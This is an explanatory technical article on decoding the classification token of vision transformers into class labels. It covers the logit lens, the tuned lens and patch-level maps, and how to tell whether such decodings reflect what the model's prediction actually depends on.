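# Interpreting the classification token in vision transformers: how it is decoded into concepts and when the decoding is faithful

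## What the classification token is and when a decoding of it is faithful

A vision transformer is a neural network that cuts an image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector and passes the vectors together through a stack of similar layers. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the design by feeding image patches instead of words to the transformer, which was already the standard architecture for text. Most vision transformers classify an image using an additional vector, called the classification token or CLS token, that doesn't correspond to any patch. This token starts out the same for every image and gathers information from the patches layer by layer, and the classifier receives only its final state.

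The classification token is an obvious place to look for an explanation of the model's answer. In a common model size, it is a list of 768 numbers that people can't read directly, so researchers have built procedures, collectively called decoding, that turn it into class names, phrases, pictures or entries from a learned dictionary of concepts. A readable decoding can still include things that played no part in the prediction, and recognizing when this happens requires some knowledge of how the model computes the token.

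### One image through the network

Take ViT-Base with 16-pixel patches, the smallest of the three model sizes that Dosovitskiy and colleagues describe, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. The image divides into a grid of 14 by 14, so $N = 196$ patches, each with 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. A learned matrix $E$ maps every patch $x^i$ to a vector of width $D$, which in this model also happens to be 768. These vectors are the patch tokens. The model puts the CLS token $x_{\text{class}}$ in front of them and adds a learned position vector to each of the 197 tokens, since otherwise it would have no record of where a patch lay:

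$$z_0 = [\,x_{\text{class}};\; x^1E;\; x^2E;\; \dots;\; x^NE\,] + E_{\text{pos}}$$

At this point the CLS token contains no information about the image, because both $x_{\text{class}}$ and its position vector are parameters that are fixed once training ends. Any information about the image that it later contains comes from other tokens.

Each of the $L$ layers (12 in ViT-Base) then makes two updates:

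$$z'_\ell = \text{MSA}(\text{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}$$

$$z_\ell = \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell$$

LN is layer normalisation. It brings the numbers within each token to a standard mean and spread, then scales and shifts every dimension by learned amounts. MSA is multi-head self-attention, the one step in which tokens exchange information. Within a single attention head, learned linear maps give every token a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$, and the match between one token's query and another's key sets how much of the other's value flows across:

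$$A = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{qk^\top}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right), \qquad \text{SA}(z) = Av$$

The softmax makes the weights in each row of $A$ positive and makes them sum to one, so each head computes, for the CLS token, a weighted average of the values of all 197 tokens, including its own. ViT-Base runs 12 heads in parallel, each of width $D_h = 64$, and a linear map combines their outputs. The MLP is a two-layer network with 3,072 hidden units that processes each token separately, so it can transform information already in the CLS token but cannot add information from the patches.

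The terms after the plus signs are residual additions. Each layer adds to a token's vector instead of overwriting it, and interpretability researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After 12 layers, the CLS token is its starting vector plus 24 additions, 12 from attention and 12 from MLPs.

One more normalisation and the classifier head complete the computation. Writing $z_L^0$ for the CLS token after the last layer, and $W$ for a matrix with one row $w_c$ per class,

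$$y = \text{LN}(z_L^0), \qquad s_c = w_c \cdot y + b_c$$

The score $s_c$ is the logit of class $c$, and a softmax over the logits gives the class probabilities. (Dosovitskiy and colleagues pre-train with a head that has a hidden layer, then replace it with this single linear layer when they adapt the model to a dataset.) *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space* (Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig, 2023) treats each row of the class matrix as a prototype of its class, because the product of that row with the token determines how probable the class is. The paper presents this as an assumption, and it is a reasonable one for a linear head.

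The last attention step in these formulas uses the patch tokens from the layer before, and nothing uses the patch tokens that the last layer outputs. In most vision-transformer classifiers, the training loss therefore does not depend on the last-layer patch tokens, as Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026) point out in *The Explainability Illusion*. If a patch token passed through the head gives a sensible class name, that is a by-product of training that the architecture does not guarantee.

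CLS and patch tokens also occupy different regions of the space, although the same weights process both. *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* (Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues, 2026) measured the cosine similarity between CLS and patch tokens in several pre-trained models (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated directions). The normalisation just before attention lowered that similarity to about zero or below, while the patch tokens stayed similar to one another. Shared weights can have this effect because the two kinds of token have their large values in different dimensions, increasingly so in deeper layers. A decoding method tuned on CLS tokens therefore may not work on patch tokens, even though both are lists of numbers of the same length.

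### Models that do not predict from this token alone

The formula for $s_c$ assumes that the head receives only the CLS token. Many models don't meet this assumption, and decoding the token in these models leaves out some, and sometimes all, of what the prediction is based on.

The simplest alternative to the CLS token is average pooling, where the head receives the mean of the final patch tokens. Dosovitskiy and colleagues at first got very poor results with it, which they traced entirely to the learning rate. With a suitable rate, the two designs performed about equally well. The researchers had kept the CLS token to stay close to the text transformer, so it is more a convention than a necessity.

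*SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) belongs to the family of CLIP, a model trained to place images and their captions close together in one shared space. It produces its image vector by attention pooling, in which a small attention layer forms a weighted combination of the patch tokens. The model has no CLS token (Wyatt, Willoughby and colleagues, 2026, *Token Pruning Needs a Protected Sink Token*), so the nearest counterpart to decode is the pooled vector.

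DINOv2 is a harder case, because it does have a CLS token and the token looks complete. Its developers trained it without labels and added a classifier afterwards. According to Schaffer and colleagues, the head supplied with the model takes the CLS token joined end to end with the mean of the last-layer patch tokens. Splitting the weights of such a head into two blocks gives

$$s = W_1\, y_{\text{CLS}} + W_2\, \bar{y}_{\text{patch}} + b$$

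and a decoding of $y_{\text{CLS}}$ covers only the first term. Since the terms simply add, anyone with the weights can compute how much of a given logit each supplies, and should do so before explaining the prediction from the token. Even the phrase "the DINOv2 classifier" does not settle which readout is meant. The evaluation in *DINOv2* (2023) tried 13 learning rates, with features from either one or four output layers, and with or without the averaged patches. That makes 52 candidate heads, of which the one with the best validation accuracy supplied the reported figure.

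In a rarer arrangement, the CLS token has an indirect role. *Disentangling Channel Semantics in Vision Transformers via Token Decorrelation and Composition-Aware Modulation* (2026) uses the final CLS token as the query in a pooling step whose keys and values all come from a separate set of memory tokens. The CLS token therefore determines how the pooled content is mixed but supplies none of it. To test this pathway, the researchers mixed heavy random noise into the CLS token and left the memory tokens intact. They report that the intact memory tokens kept predictions more reliable.

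The name "class token" can also mislead. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021), which introduced DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, uses the term for consistency with earlier work, even though the token is not attached to any label or supervision. The token in such a model can't be decoded into class names until someone trains a head.

### Four claims about a concept

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "heron", and a decoding of its CLS token returns the word "reeds". A reader could take this as support for any of four statements, and people explaining image classifiers often confuse them.

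| Claim | In the example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The concept is in the image | The photograph shows reeds | Looking at the photograph |
| The concept is decodable | A reader outside the model can recover from the token whether reeds are present | A probe, scored on images it has not seen |
| The concept is causally used | Changing the information about reeds inside the model changes the score for "heron" | An intervention on the model |
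| The explanation is plausible | People find "heron, because of the reeds" convincing | Asking people |

Researchers usually use a linear probe to test whether a concept can be decoded. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on the internal vectors of an already trained model, here the classification tokens of many images with and without reeds. If reeds nearly always appear with water in the probe's training set, the probe may learn to detect water and then report reeds in a photograph of water without reeds. Even a correct report doesn't show whether the model used the information.

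Plausibility is independent of the other three. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe an imaginary system that explains a text classifier by highlighting words. It highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust the odd-looking explanations and would make better decisions with the system than without it, even though the highlights would be unrelated to how the classifier worked. So neither users' approval nor their improved performance is evidence about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of an explanation's quality. They also exclude human-provided correct answers, because a method should explain the model's mistakes as well as its successes. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with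 their Social Attribution* (2020) likewise treats plausibility as how convincing an interpretation is, regardless of whether the model was correct or the interpretation is faithful.

From here on, an explanation is faithful if it names what the model's prediction depends on, so that changing the named thing inside the model changes the prediction. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) cites a similar definition by Camburu, in which a faithful explanation describes how the model makes its decision, which is different from giving good reasons for the answer. For example, reeds in an image may be a good reason to expect a heron, but an explanation that cites them is unfaithful if the model's prediction doesn't depend on them.

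This definition is narrower than Jacovi and Goldberg's, which requires an explanation to accurately represent the model's whole reasoning process. Two accounts could name the same concepts but disagree about how the model combines them, and dependence alone would not show which is right. But we can test whether a decoding meets the narrower definition. Faithfulness in this sense is also a matter of degree, because a logit can move a little or a lot. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue for a graded notion, because an explanation simplifies the model and loses information, so a determined critic will always find some input on which it fails. They propose asking how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs.

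### A network in which the readable unit does nothing

The difference between information that can be decoded from a network and information that the network causally uses is easiest to see when every weight is visible. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) built a network with three hidden units that adds three whole numbers $i$, $j$ and $k$. The unit with weights $W_1$ computes $i + j$, the one with weights $W_2$ computes $i + j + k$, and the one with weights $W_3$ passes on $k$. The output gives the $W_2$ unit a weight of 1 and the other two a weight of 0, so $i + j$ can be decoded from the $W_1$ unit even though that unit has no effect on the output.

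For the inputs 2, 3 and 4, the unit with weights $W_1$ holds 2 + 3 = 5, the unit with weights $W_2$ holds 2 + 3 + 4 = 9, and the unit with weights $W_3$ holds 4. The output is

$$0 \cdot 5 + 1 \cdot 9 + 0 \cdot 4 = 9$$

The network multiplies its $W_1$ and $W_3$ units by zero, so it does not reach its output by adding two numbers first and then the third. A researcher who suspected that it did would still find supporting evidence. The $W_1$ unit equals the partial sum $i + j$ on every possible input, so a probe that merely copies the unit's value scores 100%, and the remaining number $k$ can be read just as easily from the $W_3$ unit. The account is also plausible, since people add that way, and it predicts the right output every time.

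Ablation and activation patching both reveal the error. Ablation removes a component or direction, by setting it to zero or to its average, to see what changes. Activation patching replaces an internal vector with the one that the same model computes for another input; Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention. Ablating the $W_1$ unit changes its value from 5 to 0, but the output stays at 9. Patching can use a second input of 4, 5 and 6, for which the $W_1$ unit holds 9. If the network followed the suspected procedure, replacing the 5 with this 9 would change the output to 9 + 4 = 13, but the output is still 9. Patching the $W_2$ unit with its value for the second input, 15, changes the output to 15.

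The output does depend on $i$ and $j$: raising $i$ from 2 to 3 changes the result to 10. But editing the inputs alone cannot confirm the partial-sum account, because the output would follow $i + j$ even though the copy of the sum that the probe found does not affect it. The same information reaches the output by another route. Similarly, if painting out the reeds in an image lowers a classifier's "heron" score, that does not show that the score depended on the trace of reeds decoded from the CLS token. Testing that requires changing the vector from which the trace was decoded.

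A classifier head with few classes ignores most directions in the token, much as if it gave them zero weight. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) studies a vision transformer that counts objects from 1 to 10, so its head has ten rows and receives a token of 768 numbers. Ten rows can respond to at most ten independent directions. The normalised token $y$ can move any distance along the other 758 or more without changing any logit, yet a probe can still find concepts in all of them. With the thousand classes of the ImageNet dataset, the head has more rows than the token has dimensions, so every direction may affect the logits, and the question becomes how much each one does.

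An artificial network proves that a probe can decode information perfectly even if that information has no causal role, but only experiments can show how often this happens in trained models. Huang and Chang found such a mismatch in the CLS token in the middle layers of their counting model. Researchers now often treat probing as a first step. For example, *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes its own probing results as correlational and then intervenes on the model.

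### What a practitioner has to choose

Which token to decode depends on what the classifier head receives, which can be checked in its code. If the head receives only the CLS token, the final CLS token contains everything the head uses to compute the logits. If it also receives an average of the patch tokens, both need decoding. A patch token doesn't reliably represent its own square of the image, because some patch tokens, usually on uninformative background, grow unusually large and come to hold information about the whole image. Wyatt and colleagues call these tokens sinks and find them among the patch tokens of SigLIP 2, which has no CLS token or other extra token to hold that information instead. When they deleted random groups of patch tokens to see which ones mattered, always keeping the five largest reduced the apparent importance of regions outside the object by up to 62%.

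Whether a decoding is faithful also depends on the layer. At the last layer, only the classification head follows the token, so the head's weights determine how much a decoded direction affects the output. At an earlier layer, attention will still add to the token, and later layers may amplify what was decoded, cancel it or leave it unused. Early decodings can show how an answer formed, but separate evidence is needed to connect them to the answer.

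The vocabulary limits what a decoding can return. Each row of the classification head corresponds to a class in the training set, so if there is no class for reeds, decoding with the head cannot return reeds, even if the token encodes them. Free text and CLIP's shared space of images and captions widen the range. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns a large dictionary of entries by rebuilding internal vectors from a few of them at a time, and a person then has to name the entries. A procedure that always returns the nearest item from a fixed list will return one even when nothing on the list fits.

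The last choice is which claim to make, which determines what evidence is needed. Claiming that the token carries information about reeds requires a probe and held-out images, while claiming that the model answered "heron" because of the reeds requires intervening on that token at that layer and reporting how much the logit changed.

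## Reading the token with the model's own classifier

The simplest way to decode a CLS token is with the model's own classifier head. The head normally receives the token after the last layer, but the token has the same length after every layer, so a researcher can pass an earlier version through the head and see which classes score highest. A blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced this procedure, called the logit lens, in 2020 for the language model GPT-2, where it returns words. In an image classifier, it returns only classes from the training set, so decoding the token into other words requires other methods.

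### From an intermediate token to a ranking of classes

Applying the logit lens after layer $\ell$ takes four steps: take the CLS token $z_\ell^0$, apply the model's final layer normalisation, multiply by the class matrix and add the biases, then sort the classes by score. The score of class $c$ is

$$s_c^{(\ell)} = w_c \cdot \text{LN}(z_\ell^0) + b_c$$

After the last layer, this is the model's own prediction. Before that, the token lacks whatever the remaining layers will add. If $\Delta_m$ stands for everything that layer $m$ adds to the CLS token, the final logit is

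$$s_c = w_c \cdot \text{LN}\Big(z_\ell^0 + \sum_{m=\ell+1}^{L} \Delta_m\Big) + b_c$$

and the lens replaces the sum with zero, as Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, explain for language models. In a 12-layer model, a reading after layer 4 shows what the head would predict if layers 5 to 12 added nothing to the token.

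An invented example shows the arithmetic. The classifier has three classes, the token has two numbers, and the biases are zero. Real layer normalisation subtracts the mean, which with two numbers would preserve only which one is larger, so this example just divides the token by its length. After layer 4, the token (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8). After the last layer, the token (8, 6) has length 10 and becomes (0.8, 0.6).

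| Class | Row of the class matrix | Logit after layer 4 | Final logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron | (3, 0) | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Flamingo | (1, 2) | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Otter | (−1, 1) | 0.2 | −0.2 |

The lens gives "flamingo" after layer 4, while the model answers "heron". The difference comes from the (5, 2) that the later layers added.

The normalisation step is easy to leave out, but doing so can change the result. Without the division by length, the logits after layer 4 would be 9, 11 and 1. Their order stays the same, but softmax gives flamingo 88% instead of 55%. The order can also change, because real layer normalisation scales each dimension by a learned amount. If those scales were 2 and 0.5, the normalised token after layer 4 would be (1.2, 0.4), and heron would lead flamingo by 3.6 to 2.0.

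Papers differ in how clearly they describe the normalisation step. Belrose and colleagues include it in their formula, and Schaffer and colleagues apply it whenever the model has one. Vilas and colleagues, who brought the method to vision transformers, write the projection as the class matrix times the token, with no normalisation. Their formula for the model's final prediction also omits it, so this may be shorthand. Two later papers that apply the lens to the CLS token mention only the class matrix or the classifier head. Comparing layer-by-layer results across papers therefore requires checking the code for this step.

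### How the correct class rises through the layers

Vilas and colleagues wanted to know how easily the correct class can be recovered from a token at each layer. Their measure, class identifiability, depends only on where that class comes in the ranking:

$$r = 1 - \frac{\text{position of the correct class}}{|C|}$$

Here $|C|$ is the number of classes and positions start at zero, so a correct class in first place scores 1. In the invented example, heron scores 1 − 1/3 = 0.67 after layer 4 and scores 1 at the end. With a thousand classes, a correct class in last place scores 0.001.

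A score of 0.5 on this scale is no better than guessing. For example, the CLS token before the first layer is identical for every image, so the lens always ranks the classes in the same order. On a test set with equally many images per class, the correct class then lands in the middle on average. With a thousand classes, an identifiability of 0.7 in an early layer puts the correct class only around 300th.

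The experiment covered seven vision transformers, which differed in patch size, depth, training data and design, and used five images from every class of ImageNet-S, a subset of ImageNet with object outlines. In all seven, the mean identifiability of the CLS token (or of the patch tokens, in a variant that averages them instead) rose over the layers. Patch token scores also rose but varied more. The researchers also measured how often each sublayer's output gave the correct class a higher logit than its input did. Attention generally did this more often for the CLS token than for patch tokens, which makes sense because the CLS token starts with no image information.

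The same readings can show which patches matter for a class. For a chosen layer and class, Vilas and colleagues pass the CLS token through the class matrix and compute the cross-entropy loss, which falls as the probability of that class rises. They compute how the loss would change if the CLS token attended slightly more to each patch. A patch is important if extra attention to it would lower the loss. Summing these effects over layers and heads gives one map for the image.

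They tested these maps on ViT-B/32 by deleting patches and measuring accuracy. The model kept its accuracy, and sometimes improved, after losing up to 60% of the patches that the map ranked lowest. Averaged over the deletion process, accuracy was 83.6% when the least important patches were deleted first and 41.3% when the most important were deleted first. A good map should keep accuracy high in the first test and lower it quickly in the second, so an established attribution method by Chefer and colleagues did slightly better on both, with 84.5% and 39.3%.

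Vilas and colleagues also used patch deletion to compare their lens with linear probes. They trained a separate probe for every token position and layer of ViT-B/32, with ten training images per class, and ranked the patches by how well the probes predicted the correct class from them. In some layers the probes predicted the class more accurately than the lens did. But in the deletion test, the probes' ranking did not significantly identify the patches that the model's decision depended on. Unlike a probe, the lens uses only directions that the model's own head responds to.

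This comparison supports the lens less directly than it may seem. The probe ranked patches by the class information in each patch token, while the competing method ranked them by gradients through the CLS token's attention. Those gradients already describe how a patch would affect the CLS token, which gave the competing method an advantage that doesn't come from the class matrix. A closer comparison would rank the patches by their own logit-lens scores.

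### When the ranking settles

The layer at which the model reaches its answer for a particular image depends on the measure used, and a rising average does not show it. Suppose the top class for one photograph is heron at layer 5, flamingo at layers 6 to 8, and heron again from layer 9 onwards. The correct class, heron, first appears at layer 5 but settles only at layer 9. Researchers call the layer where the top class stops changing the saturation layer, which is layer 9 in this example.

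Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Beyond the Top-1*, extended this idea to lower places in the ranking. The saturation layer for place $k$ is the layer from which the class in that place no longer changes. They applied the lens to the CLS token of ViT-L/16, a 24-layer model with a thousand ImageNet classes, using 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. They analysed only images whose top class settled within the first 85% of the layers, so that the other classes had layers left in which to settle. On average, the top class settled first, then the second, and so on to the fifth.

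The tendency is real but weak. For each image, the researchers took every pair of places and checked whether the higher place had settled at a strictly earlier layer. With $C$ pairs in that order and $D$ pairs that were reversed or tied, their coefficient is

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

The coefficient averaged 0.149 for the vision transformer, so about 57% of pairs were in the expected order. Lioubashevski and colleagues call this moderate agreement, and a result this high would be very unlikely if the layers were randomly shuffled (p < 0.001). Still, only 59% of images had a positive coefficient, so the expected order is a poor guide to any single image.

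One proposed explanation is that the model works through a series of tasks, fixing the top class before turning to the second. In support of this, a simple classifier identified which of five tasks was under way from the CLS token 64% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But a GPT-2 model with random, untrained weights also settled its top predictions in order, so at least part of the effect doesn't come from training. The spacing of the class scores may also contribute. Among a thousand scores, the highest few are usually further apart than those just below them, so a small late addition to the token can swap fourth and fifth place more easily than first and second.

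Lioubashevski and colleagues also intervened on the model by copying the output of one layer from one image's run into the next layer of a second image's run. The two images had the same final answer, but their saturation layers were at least five layers apart. The second image's top class often settled at once if the copied output came from the first image's saturation layer or later, but almost never did if it came from an earlier layer. The researchers interpret this as evidence of a switch that moves the model on to the next task. However, a token copied at or after saturation already ranks the shared answer first, and the second image supports that answer too, so we would expect early settling even without a switch.

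Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) measured first appearance instead in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*. "Adversarial" in the title refers to training on blurred or noisy photographs, not on images engineered to fool the model. They fine-tuned copies of ViT-B/16 on 10,000 corrupted ImageNet images each, using three strengths of blur and three of noise, and applied the classifier head to the CLS token at every layer. On new blurred images, accuracy rose from 64.9% for the original model to 75.3% for the copy trained on the strongest blur.

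The correct class also first appeared at an earlier layer in the fine-tuned models, more clearly for blur than for noise. All the models began with about the same probability for the correct class, but those trained on the strongest corruption gave it a higher probability than the others in the middle to late layers. Gao and colleagues suggest that the improvement may occur in those layers, though they say this needs further work.

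The correct class can first lead at an earlier layer without the prediction being settled earlier. The average leaves out images for which the correct class never leads, and it counts cases where the class leads once and then drops out. Fine-tuning may also have made the middle-layer tokens more similar to the final ones, so that the head can read information that was already there in another form. Using the saturation layer instead would fix the problem with the average, but it wouldn't rule out this effect of fine-tuning.

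### Why an early reading may mislead, and a trained correction

Training fits the head to the CLS token as it is after the last layer. The training loss doesn't require the token at earlier layers to represent a heron in the direction that the heron row of the class matrix detects. A wrong reading from the lens at an early layer therefore doesn't show whether the token still lacks the information or already contains it in a direction that later layers will convert.

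Even a correct early reading needs checking. Before the first layer, the token contains no image information, so the head ranks the same class first for every image. If that class is heron, the lens will be correct for every photograph of a heron without using the image. The token contains some image information in the next few layers, but the preference for that class can persist. One way to detect it is to average the class probabilities at each layer over many images and compare them with the average final prediction.

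Belrose and colleagues made this comparison in language models and found large discrepancies. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the average distribution from the logit lens differed from the average final distribution by about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final predictions of a small model, Pythia 160M, differed from those of the much larger Pythia 12B by 0.0068 bits. In more than half the layers of two other language models, the lens's top word was often the word the model had just received rather than a plausible next word.

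The classifier may be unreliable on a token taken from an earlier layer for two reasons. First, the additions from later layers may have a non-zero average that the classifier relies on, so setting them to zero produces a token unlike any it was trained on. Second, the representation changes with depth. A few dimensions have very large values at some layers but not at others, and the way dimensions vary together also changes. These measurements come from text models, but both problems could occur in a vision transformer.

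Their remedy is the tuned lens, which gives each layer a learned matrix $A_\ell$ and a learned vector $d_\ell$ to convert its tokens before they reach the normalisation and the head:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(z) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell z + d_\ell)$$

The model and its head stay fixed. Training adjusts only the conversion, so that the class probabilities at layer $\ell$, written $p_\ell$, come as close as possible to the model's final probabilities $p_L$:

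$$\min_{A_\ell,\, d_\ell}\; \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(p_L \,\|\, p_\ell)\big]$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they match. The tuned lens is trained to match the model's own output, including its mistakes, whereas training a probe on correct labels rewards it for finding information that the model failed to use. For ViT-Base, each layer's conversion has 768 × 768 + 768 = 590,592 learned numbers.

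Suppose that in the invented classifier, the layers after layer 4 add (5, 2) on average over all images, and the conversion learns to add the same amount. The token (3, 4) becomes (8, 6), and the lens now gives "heron", as the model does. But a token of (0, 0), which contains nothing about any image, would also give "heron", by 2.8 to 1.7. A tuned reading can therefore reflect the model's usual answer as well as what the token contains about this image. Comparing it with the reading for an average token helps to separate the two.

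Belrose and colleagues tested language models with up to 20 billion parameters and found that the tuned lens was less biased than the logit lens and predicted the next word better. They also identified the directions that most influenced the tuned lens and removed them from the model's own vectors. Removing them tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output too, which is better evidence of faithfulness than a close match between the lens's predictions and the model's.

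Results with visual input are less encouraging. *LatentLens* (2026) found that the tuned lens brought small or negative gains on visual tokens inside language models. Those tokens differ from a classifier's CLS token, so the tuned lens is still worth testing on CLS, using held-out images and the plain logit lens as a baseline. Lioubashevski and colleagues also object that training every layer to imitate the final output may hide how the lower-ranked predictions change from layer to layer. The plain lens suits studying how the token develops, provided its bias is known, while the tuned lens is better for finding how early the final answer becomes predictable.

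### Applying the head to patch tokens

Researchers also pass patch tokens through the classifier head. This produces a map with one score per patch for a class such as "heron", but a high score does not necessarily mean that the model detected the bird in that patch.

A head trained on CLS tokens may not suit patch tokens. Marouani and colleagues found that the two kinds of token have almost unrelated directions as they enter attention. The two kinds also acquire class information differently. When Vilas and colleagues blocked attention between different patches in ViT-B/32, the share of last-layer patch tokens whose top class was correct fell from 60.7% to 0.12%. Blocking attention between the patches and the CLS token left the share unchanged, so patch tokens build up class information from one another and don't need to copy it from the CLS token.

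Background patches also carry that information. With the network intact, the correct class came first for 71.9% of the patches on the object and 56.2% of those on the background. When the object patches were removed from the input, the correct class still came first for 38.7% of the background patches. A background patch labelled "heron" may have gathered information from the bird through attention, or it may show reeds and water, which the model associates with herons.

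Schaffer and colleagues tested the maps on a much larger set of models. For each image, they averaged the correct class's score over the object patches and over the background patches, then counted the images in which the object scored higher. They call a model aligned if this happens in at least two thirds of images, inverted if it happens in fewer than one third, and unexplainable if it falls in between. In most classifiers, they used patch tokens from the second-to-last layer, which still affect the prediction through the CLS token's final attention step. For CLIP models, which have no class list, the score was the similarity between the patch and the caption "a photo of a" followed by the class name.

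| Model | Images where the object outscores the background | Classification accuracy on the same images |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 98.4% | 91.2% |
| DeiT-B/16 | 92.2% | 95.6% |
| DINOv2-L/14 | 63.5% | 92.6% |
| ViT-B/16, trained with SAM | 6.4% | 92.4% |
| DeiT-S/16 | 1.4% | 90.6% |
| CLIP-B/16 | 2.0% | not reported |

DeiT is a family of vision transformers with its own training recipe. SAM (sharpness-aware minimisation) is a training method that favours solutions whose loss changes little when the weights change slightly. ViT-B/16 and DeiT-S/16 have almost the same accuracy, yet their maps are nearly always opposite. In DeiT-S/16, the background almost always scores higher for the correct class than the object does. A user who trusted that map would conclude that the model classifies by background, and would find no reason to doubt this in the accuracy figures.

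The researchers ruled out several simple explanations. Unusually long patch vectors are not the cause, because a score based only on direction gave 1.3% for DeiT-S/16. In the models whose last-layer patch tokens have no effect on the loss, moving the measurement to that layer changed some figures, with CLIP-B/16 rising to 14.3%, but left every model in the same category. Scale does not correct the inversion in CLIP-type models either. All 29 checkpoints from a study of such models at different sizes were inverted, and within an architecture, more data and longer training tended to strengthen the inversion.

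The percentage records which average was higher, not by how much, so 98.4% does not mean that the maps outline objects sharply. A middling percentage can also result from two opposite patterns. In DINOv2-L/14, patch maps at the second-to-last layer were inverted for animals and showed no clear preference for other objects. It therefore makes sense to check a model separately for each class of interest, using images in which the objects have been outlined.

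To find out what causes these differences, Schaffer and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial images, each with a random object patch in random noise. The strength of the object relative to the noise had the greatest effect. Classifiers tended to produce aligned maps when the object was much weaker than the noise and inverted maps when it was much stronger. The random starting weights also mattered. In one setting for CLIP-style training, three runs that differed only in their starting weights produced an aligned, an inverted and an unexplainable model.

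### One classifier with opposite patch maps

Schaffer and colleagues also prove that a perfect classifier can have any of the three kinds of map. Their artificial image is a row of $N$ numbers. One number, at a random position, is the object and comes from a normal distribution that depends on its class $i$, with mean $\mu_i$ and spread $\sigma_i$. The others are background, with mean zero and spread $\sigma$. Write $f_i$ for the probability density of an object of class $i$ and $f_0$ for that of the background. For a number $z_n$, define

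$$\rho_{i,n} = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma}\cdot\frac{f_i(z_n)}{f_0(z_n)}$$

$\rho_{i,n}$ is how many times more probable the number is as an object of class $i$ than as background, up to the constant factor $\sigma_i/\sigma$. The best possible classifier sums $\rho_{i,n}$ over all positions to get $v_i = \sum_n \rho_{i,n}$, and gives class $i$ the logit $\log v_i + \beta_i$, where $\beta_i$ is a constant for the class.

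A transformer with one attention layer can compute this exactly. Each patch token holds its own evidence for every class, and the CLS token starts with zeros in those places. Attention gives all tokens equal weight, and its value matrix multiplies the result so that every token gains $\alpha$ times the total, where $\alpha$ is a number that the designer can choose. After this step, the entries for class $i$ are

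$$\text{CLS token: } \alpha v_i \qquad\qquad \text{patch } n\text{: } \rho_{i,n} + \alpha v_i$$

The head divides by $\alpha$, takes the logarithm and adds $\beta_i$. For the CLS token, $\alpha$ cancels and the logit is $\log v_i + \beta_i$, as required. For a patch, the head divides the token's own evidence by $\alpha$ too, although attention never multiplied it by $\alpha$:

$$\text{patch logit} = \log\!\left(v_i + \frac{\rho_{i,n}}{\alpha}\right) + \beta_i$$

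If $\alpha$ is negative, a patch with more evidence for the class gets a lower score. Suppose one object patch has evidence 6 and two background patches have evidence 1 each, so that $v_i = 8$, and let $\beta_i = 0$.

| $\alpha$ | CLS logit | Object patch | Each background patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.08 | 2.64 | 2.20 |
| −1 | 2.08 | 0.69 | 1.95 |
| 100 | 2.08 | 2.09 | 2.08 |

The theorem states that, on average, the object outscores the background for every $\alpha > 0$ and the reverse holds for every $\alpha \le -1$. The difference shrinks to zero as $\alpha$ goes to $\pm\infty$. The theorem excludes values between −1 and 0 because the argument of the logarithm could then be negative.

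The result holds on average because a background number can by chance resemble the object. To prove it, Schaffer and colleagues compare the object, with value $x$, to a single background position, with value $y$. Let $D(x, y)$ be the difference between their patch logits and $L(x)$ the probability of $x$ as an object divided by its probability as background. Swapping $x$ and $y$ reverses the sign of $D$. Averaging the two ways of writing the expected difference then gives

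$$\mathbb{E}[D] = \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x,y\,\sim\,\text{background}}\big[(L(x)-L(y))\,D(x,y)\big]$$

where the other positions stay fixed and both values now come from the background distribution. The patch formula shows that $D$ has the same sign as $\alpha\,(L(x)-L(y))$. The product inside the brackets therefore has the sign of $\alpha\,(L(x)-L(y))^2$, which is never negative for positive $\alpha$ and never positive for negative $\alpha$. As long as the class differs from the background, the average can't be zero.

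Real classifier heads are linear and take no logarithm, unlike the toy model's. Schaffer and colleagues show that a linear head keeps the predicted class and all three kinds of map, though its probabilities are no longer exact. The toy model is still very different from a trained network because it has a single attention layer and needs at least one more dimension than there are classes. ViT-Base, for example, has only 768 dimensions for a thousand ImageNet classes. The theorem also does not predict which kind of map a real model will have.

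By the theorem, the final CLS token's logits are the same for every $\alpha$, because they are the model's prediction. An inverted patch map therefore doesn't make the reading of this token any less accurate.

The theorem does not cover CLS tokens at earlier layers, since the toy model's only earlier CLS token is a constant. But these tokens share the weakness it reveals in patch maps, because the loss depends on the final logits, and different intermediate vectors can lead to the same ones. Suppose that after layer 8 the class information in the token is $-u$, and that layer 9 adds $2u$. The final token contains $u$ and gives the right answer, while the lens at layer 8 ranks the classes in roughly the reverse order. Vilas and colleagues found that average identifiability rose with depth in all seven of their models, so such a large reversal is probably not typical of these classifiers. There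 can still be exceptions to the average, however, and a model with a different training recipe needs its own check, as DeiT-S/16 did for its patches.

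## Turning the token into free text or pictures

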